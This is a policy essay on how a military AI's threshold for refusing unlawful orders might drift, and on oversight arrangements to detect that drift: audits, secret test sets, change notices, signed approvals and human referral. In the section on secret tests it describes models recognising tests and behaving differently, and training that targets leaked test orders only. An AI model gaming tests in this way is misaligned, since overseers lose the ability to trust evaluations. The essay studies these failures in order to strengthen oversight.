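In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan of 133 actions to prevent, investigate and respond to civilian harm. Just Security attributes the plan to damning press reports on botched air strikes and to demands from civil society groups. About 200 people eventually worked on it, at a cost of around $80 million a year. Some served as a "red team" to challenge proposed strikes. They were perhaps the closest human equivalent to an AI that objects to an order, except that a commander could ignore them. The Department of Defense Inspector General found that the department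 had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives by February 2025.

Hegseth then asked the military's top commanders about cutting the programme, which he considered "woke". Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that none of them wanted to abolish it. Nine chose the mildest option, a 65% cut in staff, and two rejected every proposed cut. Central Command, which later ran the war against Iran, warned that cuts would raise the risk of hitting the wrong targets. It wanted to keep all 16 of its specialists, said it needed at least nine, and ended up with one. Total staff fell from just under 200 to about two dozen.

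Unlike the FDA's officials, the commanders who wanted to keep these safeguards could not make the decision themselves. It belonged to civilian leaders, who favoured cuts. Stars and Stripes (2025) describes the leaders' aim as letting commanders focus on "lethality". The commanders may have had several motives, including protecting their own staff, but their answers fit the idea that people who expect to be held responsible for a bad strike want more help avoiding one.

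Much of the programme disappeared without a formal decision. The Inspector General noted that, as of April 2026, Hegseth had not announced a decision on the proposals to shrink it. Its steering committee had stopped meeting anyway, and one official did not want to spend money on a programme that might soon change. Officials could guess what Hegseth wanted, so he did not need to issue an order. This is closer to a drift toward compliance than either the GSA's draft clause or Hegseth's AI strategy is, although it concerns staff rather than a refusal threshold.

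After the strike on the school in Minab, the Pentagon's policy chief proposed restoring 70 full-time posts, or 35% of the original staff. This was roughly what nine commanders had asked to keep a year earlier. The recovery looks fragile. *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reports that in September the United States sent no delegation to an international meeting on protecting civilians, a project it had helped to found. The targeting data for Minab had been wrong for years, and nobody has shown that a full staff would have prevented the strike.

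### What sets the direction

| Case | Deaths or injuries that moved officials | How soon officials knew | Sense of threat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, 1962 | Babies harmed by thalidomide | Years | Low | More refusals |
| Afghanistan, 2009 | Afghans, whose anger endangered the mission | Days | Moderate | Fewer air strikes |
| Afghanistan, 2010 | US soldiers denied support | Hours | Moderate | Some restrictions eased |
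| Patriot, 2003 | British and US aircrew | Hours | High | Less automatic fire |
| Persian Gulf, 1987 | US sailors | Minutes | High | Readier to fire |
| Civilian harm plan, 2022 | Foreign civilians, after press reports | Months to years | Low | More checks on strikes |

Officials respond to harm that is visible to the people they answer to. The military changed how it used the Patriot within two weeks of the deaths of British and American airmen. It took years to respond to the deaths of Iraqi and Syrian civilians, and only did so after reporters had uncovered them. Both sets of deaths left physical evidence, so whether harm is visible in principle matters less than whether the dead have friends, colleagues or voters who can press the responsible officials.

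That office must also be able to change the rule. McChrystal was responsible for the war and could restrict air strikes in his first weeks. The commanders of 2025 would answer for future strikes but could only advise. When one person sets the threshold and another takes the blame, visible harm may lead to apologies and inquiries without changing the threshold.

Which errors people try to fix depends partly on how quickly they learn of them. The Stark's crew learned of the harm from holding fire within seconds. It may take years to establish that a strike abroad was unlawful, and by then the officials who set the rule have often moved on. A deadline can reveal one kind of error sooner without revealing the other any sooner. At the FDA, a deadline made late reviews obvious at once, but bad approvals still took years to emerge.

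A sense of threat usually makes the consequences of refusing seem worse. It made captains readier to shoot after 1987 and helped to speed up vaccines in 2020. But institutions can become more cautious even under threat, as when commanders restricted the Patriot system in the middle of an invasion. Iraqi missiles were the threat there, but aircrews were more immediately afraid of the Patriots.

These conditions come from the cases in the table, so their fit with those cases proves little. The table has only six cases, several conditions change together, and someone who chose different cases might find other conditions. None of the cases involved a machine refusing an unlawful order. They mostly concern honest mistakes about who or what was in the way, so they are better evidence about how officials respond to blame than about how software will behave.

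### Where a refusing AI would drift

All four conditions favour compliance when an AI plans strikes abroad during a war. The dead are foreigners, procurers and developers set the refusal threshold but commanders take the blame, investigations are slow, and the country feels threatened. The pressure towards compliance would be weaker if the war depended on the local population's support, as in Afghanistan, or if a strike killed allies, whose government would demand answers within hours.

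The same model could face pressure toward refusal when used at home. If it helped troops use unlawful force against protesters in an American city, the victims would be citizens, video would be available that day, and the developer's ordinary customers would see it. Citizens subjected to unlawful surveillance usually don't know about it, so the model's threshold for refusing surveillance requests could drift toward compliance for years, then shift abruptly toward refusal after a leak.

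Refusal thresholds are most likely to swing in missile defence, because both errors there are quick and deadly. Suppose the two errors are equally bad, so the best threshold is 50%. After a missile hits a ship, officials might treat a wrongful refusal as three times as bad as a wrongful compliance, which implies a threshold of 75%. After their system shoots down an airliner, they might reverse the weights and choose 25%. The threshold would average 50% over the years, even though it was wrong the whole time. Better identification of aircraft would reduce both errors, but it takes longer than changing the threshold.

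Swings could also be faster and more complete with AI than they were in Afghanistan or the Gulf. McChrystal's directive passed through many officers who interpreted it differently, and Carlson could hold his fire under the same rules that Rogers used to justify shooting. If every ship ran the same model, a change made after one disaster would reach them all in one update, and there might be no second opinion like Carlson's to show that the threshold had moved too far.

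## Arrangements that could expose a moving threshold

Armed forces could collect most of the information that the argument from blame assumes they lack. NASA, the Pentagon and other institutions have used versions of nearly every method needed, and their experience also shows how each can fail.

### Reviewing what the system carried out

Reviewing a random sample of orders can reveal unlawful ones that the system carried out, which complaints and override logs cannot do. The system would log every request along with its answer, the model version and the system prompt in force. Military lawyers outside the unit would judge whether the sampled orders were lawful, without knowing which ones the system had refused. Two lawyers should judge each order separately, because their rate of disagreement indicates how much to trust the results.

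The US Internal Revenue Service has the same problem. Its auditors mostly choose returns that look suspicious, so they learn little about the rest. The service therefore also audits some returns at random to estimate how much tax people underpay overall.

A purely random sample of orders would have to be large. In the earlier example of 10,000 orders, the retuned system carried out 9,831, of which 30 were unlawful. Lawyers who reviewed 300 of these at random would have about a 40% chance of finding no unlawful orders. Suppose that 1,500 of the orders concerned strikes or surveillance, and that these included 27 of the 30 unlawful ones. If the lawyers took their 300 from this group, they would expect to find five or six, and the chance of finding none would be about 0.2%. They would still need a small sample of the other orders, in case unlawful requests were turning up where nobody expected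 them.

The log must contain the request itself, or the lawyers have nothing to judge. The June 2026 draft of the General Services Administration's AI clause instead asked for audit logs that track activity "without capturing or displaying actual Government Data", a category that includes users' requests. The aim was to stop suppliers' staff from reading government secrets, and the Pentagon could meet it by keeping full logs on its own network for its own lawyers. Contractors also objected, in the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), that logging every use would be unworkable for employees who use AI as a general office tool. That is less of a problem for a targeting assistant, which can log requests automatically.

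Sampling will miss many near misses, such as an unlawful plan that an analyst spots and deletes without telling anyone. Aviation has a reporting scheme for near misses. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had nearly done the same after a similar misunderstanding. They told their own company, but the warning did not reach other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to an agency that could punish them. Since 1976 the reports have gone to NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences. NASA removes names before sharing the reports, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that a pilot reports within ten days. Crimes and accidents are not protected.

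A military version of NASA's reporting scheme would need a recipient outside both the chain of command and the office that buys the AI. It would also have to exclude officers who knowingly gave unlawful orders, or they could use it to escape prosecution. Anonymity would be hard to keep in a small unit where only three people had access to the system. And because people choose whether to report, the reports could reveal new kinds of error but not how often they occur, which is also true of NASA's scheme.

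### Two secret sets of orders

Real unlawful orders are rare, so testers have to write their own. Airport security is tested in the same way, because hardly any passengers carry bombs and a screener's daily record is almost no evidence of whether he would notice one. In 2015 the press reported that undercover US investigators had got mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

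Testers of a military AI would keep a fixed set of lawful orders and a fixed set of unlawful ones, run both at every update, and report the two error rates together. Using the same orders each time makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose an old version carries out 40 of 400 unlawful orders and a new version carries out 52. If the versions had faced different orders, a gap of 12 could easily be chance. With the same orders, testers can see which answers changed. Suppose the new version carries out 14 orders that the old one refused and refuses two that the old one carried out. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least that lopsided would occur about once in 240 trials, so chance is a poor explanation. Because a model's answers can vary between runs, testers should run each order several times.

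Procurement officials have already drafted much of what such testing requires. In the March draft of its clause, GSA reserved the right to run its own automated tests at any time, without showing suppliers the questions, on the system "as deployed and configured for government users". Such tests would catch changes to filters and system prompts as well as to the model. Suppliers also had to make reasonable efforts to offer a new major version alongside the old one for 30 days, or a minor one for 15, which would have let testers compare the two directly. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, report that the June draft kept the right to undisclosed tests. But the drafts did not tell officials to include unlawful orders in the tests, and an agency worried about ideological bias could use the same powers without ever testing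 whether the system obeys such orders.

Secret tests can leak, as they did between 2003 and 2004, when staff at San Francisco's airport tipped off screeners that undercover testers were on their way. A developer that learned the test orders could train its model to refuse those and little else. A model could also behave differently when it recognises a test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did when their software detected a laboratory test and reduced their emissions. Some language models can already recognise artificial tests. Testers can make tests harder to recognise by adapting real orders. They should run them on an isolated copy of the system so that no invented strike order reaches a real unit.

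The test orders will also go out of date as weapons and rules change. Testers could replace a tenth of them each year and run both the old and new sets on the same version of the model. Otherwise, a change in the score might only mean that the new orders were easier.

The harder problem may be finding people to do the work. The Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office received $10.6 million in 2024 to expand its oversight of fast-track programmes. According to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, congressional auditors found that by February 2026 the office's oversight list covered only 15 of about 110 such programmes. A model that changes every few months would add to the office's workload indefinitely.

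### Seven days to report a weaker guardrail

Tests can reveal that a threshold has moved, but suppliers often know first. GSA's March draft required them to tell the government within seven days of identifying a change that materially "decreases safety guardrails or behavioral constraints impacting lawful usage". The notice had to describe the change, its purpose, how the supplier evaluated it and any new trade-offs.

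The last three words of that phrase created a gap. A supplier could have argued that a guardrail against unlawful strikes does not affect lawful usage, so weakening it required no notice. The June draft, which the Coalition quotes, removed those words. It also changed the sentence so that "materially" seems to apply only to increases in bias. On that reading, a supplier would have to report any decrease in guardrails, however small. This matters for drift because a supplier could otherwise move a threshold in ten small steps and call each one immaterial.

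The contractors mainly objected that a company reselling someone else's model often doesn't know the model has changed unless the developer publishes release notes. They wanted a duty to report only what they knew or could reasonably discover. The complaint is fair, but under their remedy a change could still go unreported if the developer didn't disclose it. The June draft also extended duties to developers and to integrators, which Crowell & Moring describes as firms that configure a model's system prompts and guardrails for a particular use. Requiring whoever makes a change to report it would be more reliable than expecting a reseller to notice it.

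Even a perfect notice would go to the contracting officer, who may have heard complaints about refusals all year and welcome weaker guardrails. The duty would therefore create a record that might never reach anyone who would object. The duty also covers purchases through GSA, not contracts that the Pentagon signs directly with a developer.

### Counting from the original baseline

The Pentagon already has a rule for detecting small changes that add up, though it applies to weapon costs. Under the Nunn–McCurdy Act, it must notify Congress when the unit cost of a major weapon rises too far above its baseline. For years the department could set a new baseline after costs rose, which made the next increase look small. Congress closed this loophole in 2006 by adding a comparison with the original estimate. The department must now notify Congress when the unit cost rises 15% above the current baseline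 or 30% above the original one. At 25% or 50%, it must cancel the programme unless it certifies, among other things, that the weapon is essential.

A similar rule for refusals would have to use error rates, because a trained model has no explicit threshold to write down. In the earlier example of a threshold that rises from 10% to 30%, the share of unlawful orders carried out grows from 10% to 35% over ten quarters, or 2.5 percentage points a quarter. If any total rise above five points required new approval, the third quarterly increase would trigger a review.

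The choice of baseline would be contentious. A commercial model that refuses most legitimate military questions would be a bad baseline, so officials would need to correct it first and record the corrected version's error rates instead. They might then be tempted to make further corrections every year, resetting the baseline each time. Nunn–McCurdy also shows that officials can satisfy a limit without changing course. In 2024 the projected cost of the Sentinel nuclear missile had risen 81%, far past the point at which cancellation is the default. The Defense Department certified the programme and kept it, although Congress did learn the total cost.

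The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, comes closest to such a rule for weapons. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, testers must check that a weapon works in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. The directive requires new tests after later changes to confirm that critical safety features have not degraded, with automated tools where feasible. If "critical safety features" included refusing unlawful orders, each update would need the kind of test described above. But the directive covers weapon systems, and an assistant that drafts a strike plan for an officer probably isn't one. Its reach is disputed even for weapons because people disagree about what counts as autonomous, as Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous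 Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

President Trump's June memorandum ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, and Small Wars Journal reports that the department must then review the directive every year. A week after the order, US Senator Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth in a letter how he would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or reduced human judgment. The deadline passed in early September, and apparently no revised text had been made public by early December. Annual reviews could keep the rules current, but they could also loosen the retesting requirement a little each year, so Congress would have reason to compare each edition with the 2023 text.

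Outsiders may not learn how the department applies its rules. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked whether any weapon had gone through the senior review, the Pentagon did not answer. Some secrecy is justified, because an enemy who knew that a system refused strikes near hospitals could store ammunition beside them. But the department could tell Congress how the rates of wrongful compliance and wrongful refusal had changed, in a classified report if necessary, without revealing which orders the system refuses.

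### Signing for the change

A signed record of each threshold change would name the official who approved it and give the rates of wrongful compliance and wrongful refusal before and after. If investigators later traced an unlawful strike to an order that the earlier version would have refused, they would know which official to question. The approver would therefore have less reason to choose a high threshold.

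NASA's experience suggests that requiring someone to sign off is not enough if that person is also responsible for meeting a schedule. After the loss of the shuttle Columbia, the accident board recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the safety requirements and be the only body able to waive them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA created one in 2005, then soon replaced it with a looser system run largely through engineers at its field centres.

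Separate signatures proved useful at NASA in June 2006. The agency's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned some of the foam on its tank. Michael Griffin, who led the agency, overruled them, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely, which proves little about the risk, but because everyone's position was on record, nobody could later claim that the agency had not known about it.

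That episode also helps to answer the view that accountable officials should be free to choose a high threshold. Emil Michael complained that a private company should not overrule an elected government, and a public record of approvals would not give a company that power. A secretary of war who thinks slow decisions will lead to more deaths than a few extra unlawful acts could say so, state the expected numbers and sign the approval. Congress or a successor would then know the policy and could disagree with it. An official may decide how to treat doubtful orders but may not legally authorise ones he knows to be unlawful.

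Recording who overrode each refusal is riskier. Officers who fear the record may reword a request until the system accepts it, or let a wrongful refusal stand even though it endangers their troops. Reviewers would have to credit correct overrides as well as investigate bad ones, and the log should link reworded requests to the original refusal. Officials may also avoid signing anything by applying pressure informally, for instance by telling a developer over lunch that users are unhappy.

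### Referring doubtful orders to a person

A system that can only comply or refuse will wrongly comply with or wrongly refuse some doubtful orders. A third option is to pass such orders to a military lawyer or a second officer. The electrical engineer C. K. Chow worked out the mathematics of this option in the 1950s for machines that read printed characters and could set aside unclear ones.

Let *C* again be the loss from a wrongful compliance, *R* the loss from a wrongful refusal, and *p* the probability that the order is unlawful. Let *h* be the loss of time and attention from a referral. If the reviewer always decides correctly, the system should carry out an order when *pC* is less than *h*, refuse it when (1 − *p*)*R* is less than *h*, and refer everything in between. With *C* = 9, *R* = 1 and *h* = 0.2, it would carry out orders with less than about a 2% chance of being unlawful and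 refuse those with more than an 80% chance.

Real reviewers make mistakes. Suppose they approve every lawful order, and also some of the unlawful ones:

| Unlawful orders that reviewers approve | Best range for referral (chance that the order is unlawful) |
|---|---|
| None | 2% to 80% |
| Half | 4% to 15% |
| Four in five | None: refuse above 10%, carry out the rest |

If reviewers approve more than about 78% of the unlawful orders they see, referral is worse than the original single threshold. Such careless approval is plausible. A 2006 review of studies found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts from medical software, though many alerts were unhelpful. In 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that officers in Gaza often spent about 20 seconds on each target that an AI system called Lavender suggested, mainly to check that the target was male. The Israeli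 military disputed this account and said its analysts examined targets independently.

Referral could also hide a drift toward compliance. A developer could turn most refusals into referrals and report a very low refusal rate while tired reviewers approved nearly everything. The test sets should therefore measure what the system and its reviewers do together. Airports also test their screeners with software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices. A military could similarly add invented unlawful orders to a reviewer's queue, as long as nobody could execute them. Reviewers who approved too many of these orders would need fewer cases or more time.

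The strongest objection to referral is delay. If waiting is nine tenths as bad as a wrongful refusal, referral stops being worthwhile even with perfect reviewers. Against an incoming missile, waiting may be just as bad, so commanders would have to settle the rules for missile defence in advance. But a lawyer can usually take ten minutes to review a planned strike on a building that has stood in the same place for years. The Pentagon's directive would not require an autonomous weapon already in use to make such referrals. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, but it can then operate without a human in the loop.

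The system also needs a default for when no reviewer answers. If it carries out the order after two minutes without a reply, the refusal threshold rises for every order in the queue on a busy night. If it refuses, operators will see referral as a slower refusal and complain just as much.
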